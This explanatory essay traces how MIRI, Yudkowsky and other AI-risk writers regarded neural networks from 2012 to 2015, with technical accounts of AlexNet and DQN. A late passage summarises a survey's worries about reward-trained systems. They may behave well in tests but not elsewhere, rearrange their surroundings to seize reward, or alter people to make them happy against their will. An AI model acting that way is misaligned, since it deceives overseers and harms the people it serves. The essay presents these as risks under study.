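# How AI risk writing treated neural networks, 2012 to 2015

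## Neural networks, AlexNet, DQN and the people writing about AI risk

Between 2012 and 2015, neural networks went from one machine learning method among several to the leading one. In the same years a few people, mostly in Berkeley and Oxford, wrote papers, blog posts and books arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, might be dangerous. Readers have since argued about how much attention those writers gave neural networks and whether their arguments apply to such systems. People still go back to the early texts to check, because every leading general-purpose AI model in 2026 is a neural network.

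### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the products. It then passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The weights start out as random numbers, and training changes them without anyone picking them by hand.

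A unit with two inputs, 1 and 2, and weights of 0.5 and 0.1 outputs 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.3 too low. Training moves each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, by an amount proportional to both the error and that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03, to 0.53, and the second by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06, to 0.16. The same inputs now give 0.85, which halves the error. The next example will change the weights differently, and after many examples they settle on values that work tolerably well for all of them.

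The calculation is harder in a network with several layers, because a weight near the input affects the output only through the units after it. Several research groups independently discovered backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Backpropagation caused great excitement in the 1980s but then disappointed people, because networks with many layers proved very hard to train.

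In symbolic AI, also known as Good Old-Fashioned AI or GOFAI, a programmer writes down symbols and rules, for instance that any animal with feathers is a bird, and the program draws logical conclusions from them. Anyone who reads the rules can see why the program classed a penguin as a bird, and can correct a rule that is wrong. The weight of 0.53 in the example above can't be read this way, because it means something only in combination with the other weights, and a large network has millions of them. Connectionism is the view that intelligence is best explained or built with networks of simple units rather than with explicit symbols and rules.

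### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of roughly 15 million labelled photographs. From 2010, a yearly contest used part of it, about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, to compare programs that recognise objects. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's top five guesses.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, built the 2012 winner and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Their network had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, in eight layers. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning that a small filter slides across the image and applies the same weights at every position. In the other three, every unit took input from every unit of the layer before. The network was too big for the memory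 of one graphics processor (a chip made for video games that is also good at the arithmetic neural networks use), so they split it across two. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days.

AlexNet's top-5 error is reported as both 15.3 percent and 16.4 percent, and both figures are right. A single network had an error of 18.2 percent, and averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered it to 16.4. Krizhevsky and colleagues reached 15.3 by adding two more networks that they had first trained on a larger release of ImageNet. The contest organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives 16.4 percent as the main entry and 15.3 separately as the result with extra data. The second-placed team, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent and a team from Oxford had 27.0, so even the single network would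 have won by eight points.

The losing Tokyo entry also learned from the training images, so it was not symbolic AI. It averaged several classifiers, each trained on statistical summaries of image features. People had designed these features, the measurements of the picture from which the learning started, by hand. AlexNet learned the features as well as the classifier, starting from the pixels. Much of the machine learning of the time was like the Tokyo entry, and an author who wrote "machine learning" in 2012 or 2013 was not necessarily thinking of neural networks.

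Neural networks had been unwelcome in computer vision. In a prologue added when their paper was reprinted in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that, at about the time of their own work, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They concluded that "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks, given enough data and computation. They wrote this after their method had succeeded, so their account may be slanted in its favor. The 2012 paper is better evidence of what an attentive outsider could have known. In it, they wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply by waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets.

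Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two of the Toronto result, and the networks improved. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the best contest error as 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.57 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person.

The team entered the contest as "SuperVision", and "AlexNet", after Alex Krizhevsky, became the usual name later. A writer in 2013 could well have referred to the result without using the word "AlexNet", so searching the old texts for it may miss some references.

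### DQN

AlexNet only labelled pictures. A year later DeepMind, a London company that Google bought early in 2014, trained a network to choose actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) applied one design, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), to seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from around 1980.

DQN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training favours actions that lead to more reward in the long run. Its input was the last four screen frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. The reward was the change in the game's score. Some games award points by the thousand and others one at a time, so the researchers counted every gain during training as +1 and every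 loss as −1. They did not give the network the rules or any labels showing which shapes on the screen were balls, bats or enemies.

For each available joystick action the network put out one number, written $Q(s,a)$: an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. No one can supply the correct value of $Q$ the way a person can supply the label "leopard". DQN therefore built its target out of the reward it had just received and its own estimate for the next situation $s'$:

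$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. If the agent gains 1 point, the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network had output 5.0, training would adjust the weights to bring its output closer to 5.5, as in the example of the single unit.

Training can diverge, or run out of control, when its target shifts along with the weights, as earlier researchers had shown. Successive frames of a game are also poor training material because they are nearly identical. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this through "experience replay". The program stored its most recent million steps and trained on small random samples of them, so each update drew on many different stretches of play. They saw no divergence in any game, but they had not proved that it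 couldn't happen.

The table gives average scores, except for the human figure, which is an expert player's median score after about two hours of playing each game. The last column rescales DQN's 2013 scores so that random play is 0 and the human is 100, a measure DeepMind adopted for its 2015 results.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
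| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

DQN beat the expert at three games and scored near the bottom of the scale at three others. Mnih and colleagues said it did badly at those three because they require a strategy that extends over long stretches of time. They called its performance on Beam Rider "close to human performance", which is a generous description of a score of 53. Readers interested in general AI may have found the scores less striking than the use of the same network design and learning settings for all seven games. The one exception was Space Invaders, where the researchers changed how often the agent picked an action because the lasers blinked in and out of view.

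The second version appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015 and covered 49 games. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them. DQN was now compared with a professional games tester, and it scored above 75 on the scale used in the table on more than half of the games. The phrase "human-level control" in the paper's title is a fair summary of the middle of the range but not very informative about either end. In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Nobody had programmed that strategy, which DQN learned in training because it earned points.

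### The people writing about AI risk

The oldest of the institutions is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. It announced its present name on 30 January 2013, after selling its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreeing to give up its similar name. MIRI (2013) said the new name also reflected a shift towards technical research.

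That research was mathematics. In November 2012, a month before the Toronto group presented its paper, the institute held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection with four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. Five more workshops followed in 2013. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 different researchers attended them. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. The field they were trying to start was called Friendly AI, the study of how to build an AGI whose goals are good for people.

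At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, wrote or co-wrote much of the institute's strategy material. Nate Soares, who first attended a workshop in 2013, took over as executive director in June 2015.

LessWrong is a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, morality and AI. MIRI described the site as its own and published some of its open problems there. But anyone could register and post, so a LessWrong thread is evidence of what readers were discussing, not of MIRI's views.

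The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, where he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI had close ties to MIRI. It hosted MIRI's November 2013 workshop, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom co-wrote an article, "Why We Need Friendly AI", which came out online that year.

According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, nearly all work on AI safety in 2014 took place at MIRI and FHI, which spent $1.75 million between them. Spending roughly doubled in 2015, partly because companies were starting to take an interest. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, began its investigation of the subject by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. With so few people working on AI safety, whether a paper mentioned AlexNet could depend on one person's reading habits, so a single omission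 is weak evidence of what the group as a whole thought.

A text's date also limits what its omissions can show. No text from before December 2013 could have cited DQN, and none from the summer of 2012 could have mentioned AlexNet.

| Date | Neural networks | Writing on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | First workshop of the later MIRI |
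| December 2012 | AlexNet paper | |
| 2013 | | "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", in the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses* |
| June 2013 | | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents |
| August 2013 | | Muehlhauser, "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems" |
| December 2013 | DQN preprint, seven games | MIRI workshop that led to seven technical reports |
| July 2014 | | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* |
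| December 2014 | | MIRI's technical research agenda |
| February 2015 | DQN in *Nature*, 49 games | |
| December 2015 | Contest error down to 3.57 percent | |

Some of these texts are older than their publication dates suggest. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists Yudkowsky's chapter "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", also in *Singularity Hypotheses*, among the year's output, but according to a footnote the chapter is only an abridgement of the 2008 paper at the top of the table.

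## Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of neural networks and how it was later read

Yudkowsky made his best-known remarks about neural networks before 2012, in 2007 and 2008 blog posts on Overcoming Bias, where he wrote before LessWrong existed. People who think he misjudged neural networks usually quote these posts, as do his defenders.

*Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998) is an earlier mailing-list reply to someone who expected memory, imagination and intuition to emerge from artificial neural networks, because even very simple ones were already good at some tasks. In it, Yudkowsky contrasted connectionism with "classical AI", his name for symbolic AI. Ten years later he was telling people that this was a bad way to divide up the field.

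### The posts of 2007 and 2008

"The Outside the Box Box" (2007) is a short essay about originality. Yudkowsky complained that people who urge others to think outside the box usually point out exactly where the outside is. His example from AI was neural networks. He wrote that everyone outside the field had the same revolutionary idea, that logical AI had failed for decades and so the answer must be neural networks, which work just like the brain. He replied that this idea had been around for three decades and that there was still "no general intelligence", and he joked about aging hippies. The essay contains no technical argument against neural networks.

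"Logical or Connectionist AI?" (2008) is longer and explains how the networks work. Yudkowsky began with the perceptron of 1957, a single output unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It can't learn "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is greater than $t$. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so $t$ can't be negative. It must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ are each greater than $t$. But then $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $2t$, which is at least $t$, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out this limit in 1969, and by Yudkowsky's account it stopped neural network research for ten years.

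More layers don't help if every unit only multiplies and adds, because a single layer could do the same thing. Units with a non-linear step get around this, but nobody knew how to train several layers of them until backpropagation. Yudkowsky called backpropagation clever and said that it worked well on a wide class of real problems. He was amazed that it had taken, by his count, seventeen years to get there from the perceptron, when without hindsight he would have guessed three days at most. He concluded that progress in mathematics can be very slow, so it was foolish to put off work on Friendly AI on the grounds that AGI was 30 years away.

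The rest of the post criticizes how people had promoted neural networks. Yudkowsky said their promoters left out the mathematics and presented them as a revolt against logic, contrasting flexibility and decentralization with rigid rules. He thought a trained network was just a system with adjustable numbers that moves step by step towards better performance. The contrast between logic and neural networks also left out every other design. Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, are parallel and decentralized, as neural networks are supposed to be, and they also follow provably from the axioms of probability theory. Yudkowsky said they didn't fit anywhere on a spectrum from logic to neural networks.

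Yudkowsky objected to treating symbolic AI and neural networks as two opposing sides because it turned the failures of one into evidence for the other. He called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy: every AI so far has failed, no AI so far has had lemon glazing, and therefore an AI with lemon glazing will succeed. He did believe that symbolic AI would never lead to AGI, even on a computer as big as the moon, but he said this came from his own view of what intelligence is, and that a thousand failed programs did not show it. Neural networks had also been "failing" for 30 years, by which he meant not yet succeeding, and he didn't think this alone supported any particular conclusion. This is more careful than the 2007 essay, which plainly uses the thirty years without general intelligence to mock the idea.

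In other posts from those years, Yudkowsky argued that a program can be parallel and interconnected like a brain without being intelligent like one, because two things that share one property need not share another. An earthworm's brain also has neurons, and nobody expects it to be very intelligent. He thought a network trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains might owe their abilities to the natural selection that shaped their design rather than to being made of neurons. As an example of real inspiration from biology, he described a walking robot that learned to run in about a minute. Its network had around twenty neurons, and its builders had written a separate equation for each.

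These are good objections to bad arguments for neural networks. They don't show that neural networks would fail, and by Yudkowsky's own rule about failed programs, they can't be used to conclude that. They also don't address a better argument for neural networks. Someone who took the comparison with the brain seriously could have expected human-like abilities only from networks roughly the size of a human brain, which nobody could build in 2008. On that view, thirty years of disappointment were to be expected, and the thing to watch was the price of computing. A LessWrong reader later remarked that if the received wisdom had been "we need faster computers", it would have aged well. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote something close to that about their own network in 2012.

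Yudkowsky's blog post is poor evidence that he objected to neural networks on safety grounds, although people cite it for that. Later readers often miss that he called a neural network "more analyzable" than a symbolic program in the post. He explained that a network does its work on a chip where he could look at it, whereas a symbolic program relies on whoever typed in the symbols. In his book chapter of the same year, he called neural networks opaque and counted this against them as a basis for Friendly AI. Both can be true, since a person may understand a training method well and still be unable to read what it has produced.

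MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, put Yudkowsky's post up for discussion again on LessWrong on 29 October 2012, the same autumn that AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The summary described logical and connectionist AI as just two of many possible designs. Nobody commented, but that may mean very little, since readers had discussed the original at length four years before.

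### What Yudkowsky said in October 2013

The best dated evidence of Yudkowsky's views between AlexNet and AlphaGo is a conversation on 27 October 2013. He and Muehlhauser met three people who had doubts about MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the exact words are less reliable than the general argument.

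In the full transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei asked Yudkowsky to imagine that someone, probably Google and perhaps within 10 or 20 years, had built a system that could see about as well as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky first asked whether the system was "neuromorphic", meaning that it worked the way the brain does. He found it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing. If so, a machine that saw the way humans do could probably learn many other things, while one that saw in some other way might be good only at seeing.

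Amodei then said the system was statistical, "sort of like the neural network", and not directly inspired by neuroscience. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to put such a vision module into a Friendly AI, provided people understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs and didn't choose actions, though he wasn't sure you could do very much with it. This exchange took place a year after AlexNet, which neither of them mentioned. Amodei's figure of 10 or 20 years now looks slow for the narrow task of labelling photographs, at which networks did better than a trained person in 2015, but he had a broader system in mind.

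Yudkowsky went on to say that, at the present level of power, all of statistical machine learning was "fine", and programs that learn how to act were basically fine too if nobody used them to control an AI's changes to itself. The same algorithms on a moon-sized computer would worry him much more. In 2008 he had said that symbolic AI would never succeed even on such a computer. He didn't say in 2013 that learning algorithms would succeed, and he wasn't speaking only of neural networks. But a program must have some capability to be worth worrying about, so the remark suggests that he thought the learning methods of the day might become dangerous with enough computing power.

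Yudkowsky expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction for some time. When Steinhardt described programs that infer what a driver wants from how the driver handles different road surfaces, Yudkowsky asked whether people had labelled the surfaces beforehand, which they had. He said he would have been very impressed if the program had come up with the concept of slipperiness on its own. He also imagined a program with no prior knowledge of video games watching someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and inferring that the player wanted to survive. Steinhardt pointed out that reinforcement learning had already played the game, but that was an easier task. DQN, which DeepMind made public two months later, would not have passed Yudkowsky's test either, because it received the score and didn't have to infer anyone's goal.

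Muehlhauser guessed in the same conversation that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Yudkowsky didn't expect a smooth commercial path to superintelligence, because he anticipated a sudden jump in how sophisticated machines' concepts could be. He twice spoke of how things would stand in 30 years, though more as a manner of speaking than as a forecast.

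### The AlphaGo statement of January 2016

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none at Go, a board game with far too many possible moves for the methods that had worked in chess. AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A policy network picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on records of strong players' games, then improved them by having the program play against itself. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead, examining only a small part of the possible continuations. AlphaGo won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs.

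Yudkowsky responded on Facebook the same day. He wrote that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before AGI, and that this news was one, unlike Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov or robotic cars. A commenter called user-inactivated copied the statement to the discussion site Hubski while the news was fresh, and the copy matches the text that LessWrong readers quote.

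The Go result alarmed Yudkowsky because it suggested that human neural intelligence might not be very complicated, and that current algorithms might already have hit on some of its foundations. Strong human players learn Go largely by intuition, which he attributed to the cortex's ability to generalise. If deep learning could do something similar at Go, researchers might be getting close to algorithms that generalise as the cortex does. He did not think that deep learning in particular would turn out to be "the Game Over algorithm".

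The statement also refers to DQN without naming it. Yudkowsky wrote that "a previous real sign" was a single network architecture that learned to play many different old computer games. He wrote this eleven months after DeepMind's paper in *Nature* and two years after the preprint, so it doesn't show what he thought of the Atari results when they came out.

Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2016 is close to what he had told Amodei in 2013. If most of the cortex runs on one general method, then a program that matches people at a task they do by intuition may use part of that method. This differs from the argument he had mocked in 2007 and 2008, that networks would be intelligent because they looked like brains. In 2016 he was reasoning from what networks could do to the conclusion that they might have something important in common with brains.

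One LessWrong reader objected that when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess, people could equally have announced that search was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. Others noted that Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, and that many tasks lack anything like the large stock of professional games on which AlphaGo trained. Someone quoted a comment that Fan Hui ranked only 633rd in the world. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky cared about the method, not the victory. That answers the objection about ranking but only partly answers the comparison to chess. A better answer is that Deep Blue's methods had achieved little outside chess, whereas by 2016 neural networks trained in broadly similar ways had succeeded with photographs, Atari games and Go.

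A few weeks later, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), Yudkowsky prematurely drew lessons about what superhuman play looks like from AlphaGo's early victories over one of the world's best players. He then added a note saying that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated those lessons.

### The dispute over what he had believed

*When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (Bouchard, November 2023) compares the 2008 post with a talk in which Yudkowsky warned that companies might soon build something smarter than humanity out of "giant, inscrutable matrices". Bouchard had looked through Yudkowsky's published writing but could not find when or why his view had changed.

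Gwern Branwen, a writer who has followed deep learning closely, argued that Yudkowsky had mainly objected to neural networks because they were black boxes and would be extremely hard to make safe, and had never denied that they could work. Branwen thought Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, but admitted to the same error and said that nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked at neural networks had made it. In 2008 neural networks were very unimpressive. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher who promoted them tirelessly, could show little more than a win in a contest on handwritten digits. The one exception Branwen named was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected deep learning to take off and reach human level in the mid-2020s. Branwen thought Legg was partly right for the wrong reasons, because about half of Legg's confidence came from neuroscience that later deep learning mostly did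 without.

Parts of the 2008 post fit Branwen's account. Yudkowsky praised backpropagation, refused to draw conclusions from past failures and admired the running robot. The phrase "nearly everyone" is harder to defend. Branwen also rated Hans Moravec fairly well. Moravec, a roboticist, projected in 1988 from the growth of computing power that machines would equal humans in about 40 years. Another commenter recalled a 2007 lecture at Google, apparently by Geoffrey Hinton, on a network whose layers narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened again. It learned to reproduce unlabelled images of handwriting, and a small second network then used the outputs of those few dozen units to recognise the characters. The task was modest, as Branwen said, but learning from unlabelled data gave some reason to expect more.

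The case against Yudkowsky relies on his tone. A LessWrong commenter collected his remarks and asked whether they were more likely to come from someone who expected neural networks to succeed or someone who didn't. Besides the hippies and the voodoo doll, the collection included a passage in which someone builds a brain-like network and waits for intelligence to emerge: "And nothing happens. Why should it?" It also included Yudkowsky's reply to a comment under the 2008 post: "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." His defenders pointed out that he was answering someone who used the name Marvin Minsky and was defending the 1969 book on perceptrons, at a time when "neurons" meant something much weaker than it does now. The critic replied that Yudkowsky was stating a general opinion, since he referred people to his other posts.

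The running robot is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because Yudkowsky could admire it and still expect nothing from networks like AlexNet. Its builders wrote an equation for each of its twenty neurons and understood how the whole system worked, whereas the networks that became dominant after 2012 had millions of weights that nobody had chosen.

One defender suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen the power of modern networks, he would probably not have written about it publicly, because he would have worried about their safety. The critic answered that someone with a dangerous secret can avoid the subject, and that Yudkowsky could have published a hash of his prediction, a string of characters that would hide the text but let him prove later when he wrote it. No one has produced such a record. The defender then said he had never meant to claim that Yudkowsky foresaw the networks'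 power, and granted that the posts count against Yudkowsky's judgment of which research would succeed.

The two sides ended up closer on what Yudkowsky had expected, and his own later statements agree with them. In September 2016 he wrote that it was amazing that neural networks worked at all and that AlphaGo's existence was still blowing his mind. In 2017 he wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought its type of network would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. These statements don't show that he ever thought neural networks incapable of general intelligence in principle, and the 2008 post doesn't say so either. "Wrong on timing" is fair if it means that he thought they might work someday, but nothing he published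 before 2012 identifies large trained networks as the likely route, so the phrase is too kind if it suggests that he expected them and only had the date wrong.

People have relied on memory for Yudkowsky's views in the years between AlexNet and AlphaGo. Bouchard recalled a Facebook discussion from some time between 2014 and 2017 in which Yudkowsky said that deep learning's success had shifted his beliefs but that he still didn't think neural networks were the royal road to AGI. Bouchard remembered less clearly that Yudkowsky leaned towards symbolic AI. A later forum comment repeated the claim about symbolic AI as fact and dated it to around 2015 or 2016. The recollection about neural networks is plausible, since in January 2016 Yudkowsky was still saying that deep learning in particular need not be the final algorithm. The claim about symbolic AI conflicts with what he wrote in 2008 about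 symbolic AI and the moon-sized computer, and with the 2013 conversation, where he said that first-order logic was a bad fit for the world. He may have changed his mind, or Bouchard may have confused symbolic AI with the mathematically well-understood designs that Yudkowsky did prefer.

One commenter recalled that everyone around MIRI had seemed surprised that AlphaGo arrived in the 2010s rather than the 2020s or 2030s, but when asked, couldn't remember what that impression was based on. Yudkowsky's claim to some foresight also rests on memory. He wrote in the AlphaGo statement that he had already named a neural algorithm far ahead of the trend at Go as a warning sign "in private conversation". In the 2013 transcript he was already reasoning from the cortex to machines that generalise, which supports the idea behind that claim, but the transcript contains no such prediction about Go.

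## Papers that listed the possible routes to general AI

Yudkowsky often gave his opinions in passing, in posts and conversations. Between 2012 and 2014, he and others at or close to MIRI also wrote longer, more formal texts about when AGI might arrive, what could speed it up and how to respond to the danger. None of the four main texts ranks neural networks against symbolic AI or other technical approaches.

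### What could speed up or slow down AI

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is a short introduction to the subject by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon. It appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2013, but they wrote it before AlexNet. Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, and had posted a preprint by 31 March 2012, about six months before the contest.

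Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly more capable AI would follow. They didn't trust experts' forecasts or simple extrapolation enough to name a date. Instead, they listed things that might slow progress or speed it up. Progress might slow if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) ended, if the easy discoveries ran out, if society collapsed, or if people decided they didn't want AI. It might speed up because of more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, advances in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, and the rewards for whoever built human-level AI first.

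Muehlhauser and Salamon discussed neural networks under psychology and neuroscience. They described neural networks as a method imported from neuroscience, and credited them and reinforcement learning with significant progress in AI. They expected neuroscience to provide more ideas. Their account is much friendlier than Yudkowsky's joke about the voodoo doll.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also gave data a large role, crediting the biggest gains in speech recognition and translation to huge collections of human speech and text more than to faster machines or cleverer hand-written programs. AlexNet combined several items on their list: a massive dataset, cheap hardware and a method partly inspired by neuroscience. But the list is so broad that almost any success in AI would have matched something on it, so it doesn't show that they expected this particular combination to do better than others.

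Muehlhauser returned to the question of when AI would arrive a year later, in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). Several journalists had just written about it, including Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones*, who thought AIs would be as smart as humans by 2040. Muehlhauser answered that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. He listed several developments that could upset a forecast, including a breakthrough in neuroscience that let researchers copy the brain's methods. The post became a standard reference, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of an online reading course on Bostrom's book, paired it with Bostrom's pages on expert opinion.

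### What happens after the first AGI

Yudkowsky's 93-page report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" is about a later stage, when machines improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same, until machines were far more intelligent than humans. In the report's abstract, which appears in MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that people had made very little attempt to treat Good's idea formally. He proposed to do so by studying "returns on cognitive reinvestment," or how much additional intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

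An AI's improvement of itself could level off or accelerate, depending on the rate of return. Suppose the first round of work produces one unit of improvement, and each later round produces half as much as the round before. The total, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, never exceeds 2. If each round instead produces one and a half times as much as the last, the total after ten rounds is about 113 and still rising. The real process would be much messier, and people who disagree about an intelligence explosion often disagree about which of these cases it would resemble.

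Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the improvement of chess programs. He wanted each side to write down the return curve it assumed, so that the curve could be tested against history. This approach is so general that it makes little difference whether the machine is a neural network, because better algorithms, faster computers and more computers are all ways of investing in intelligence.

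That is a good reason for the report not to discuss designs, but neural networks could still have supplied evidence. For example, Krizhevsky and his colleagues predicted that faster processors and bigger datasets would improve their results, which is a claim about the returns on extra computing power. The prediction covered only one task, and human engineers would do the reinvesting. But it was about a learning system, whereas the chess programs of the time relied heavily on search and on people's knowledge of the game.

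### Neural networks as pupils in ethics

Sotala (2013) announced *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of what people had proposed to do about dangerous AGI, by Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. They revised it for the journal *Physica Scripta*, which received the manuscript in April 2014 and published it online that December (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015). The article sorts the proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AGI, and designs meant to make the AGI itself safe. It doesn't list routes to AGI, but a footnote refers readers elsewhere for a list.

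The main text does not mention deep learning, ImageNet or Atari. When the journal accepted it in November 2014, AlexNet was two years old and the DQN preprint was nearly one. But Sotala and Yampolskiy said in another footnote that they had not had time to properly consider even *Superintelligence*, which they called an important work in the field. The journal article is therefore mostly evidence of what they thought worth covering in 2013.

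Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed neural networks, which they called "connectionist systems", in a passage about building AGIs that resemble people. They wrote that these systems can learn patterns from data without being told what the patterns are. Some had learned to sort examples into categories much as humans do. Other researchers had therefore suggested that a connectionist AGI might learn moral principles too complicated to write down as rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy connected this with virtue ethics, the tradition in which people become good through habit and practice rather than by following a formula. They added in a footnote that methods other than neural networks also showed promise for modelling how people classify things.

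One safety argument for neural networks is that, if nobody can define human values exactly, a system that learns from examples has an advantage over one that needs a definition. Sotala and Yampolskiy took this argument seriously enough to put human-like designs on their shortlist for the long term, but ranked them below value learning. In value learning, an AI works out what people want from their behaviour and other evidence, then acts on it. Human-like designs seemed to them less reliable but possibly easier to build.

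The plan to build human-like AGI raised several worries. A small departure from the human pattern might produce values that most people would hate, and getting the details right might require a deep understanding of the brain. Even an exact copy would have human faults, and humans have a long record of abusing power. Designers would also have a reason to make AGIs less human, since a very different machine might be more capable.

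Their criticism of training by reward is closer to present-day concerns. They wrote that a system trained this way may behave correctly in tests without being safe anywhere else, because the processes behind its behaviour may be quite unlike those of a person who acts the same way. A reinforcement learner also always aims to get as much reward as it can. People have to arrange its surroundings so that it gets the reward only when it does what they want, and this stops working once the system is powerful enough to rearrange the surroundings itself. Bill Hibbard had once proposed rewarding AGIs for human happiness, but had withdrawn the idea because such a machine might alter people to make them happy against their will. These objections apply whether or not the learner is a neural network, so they also apply to a much more powerful successor of DQN.

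Elsewhere, the survey's authors showed how they pictured an AGI when they compared it with an "upload", a person's mind run on a computer by scanning and simulating their brain (whole brain emulation). They expected an AGI to be easier to improve than an upload, because an AGI "programmed using traditional means" must be easy for its engineers to modify or the project would be unmanageable. They made an exception for artificial life, roughly the simulation of evolving organisms. They could also have named a trained neural network, which engineers can retrain but can't edit one belief at a time.

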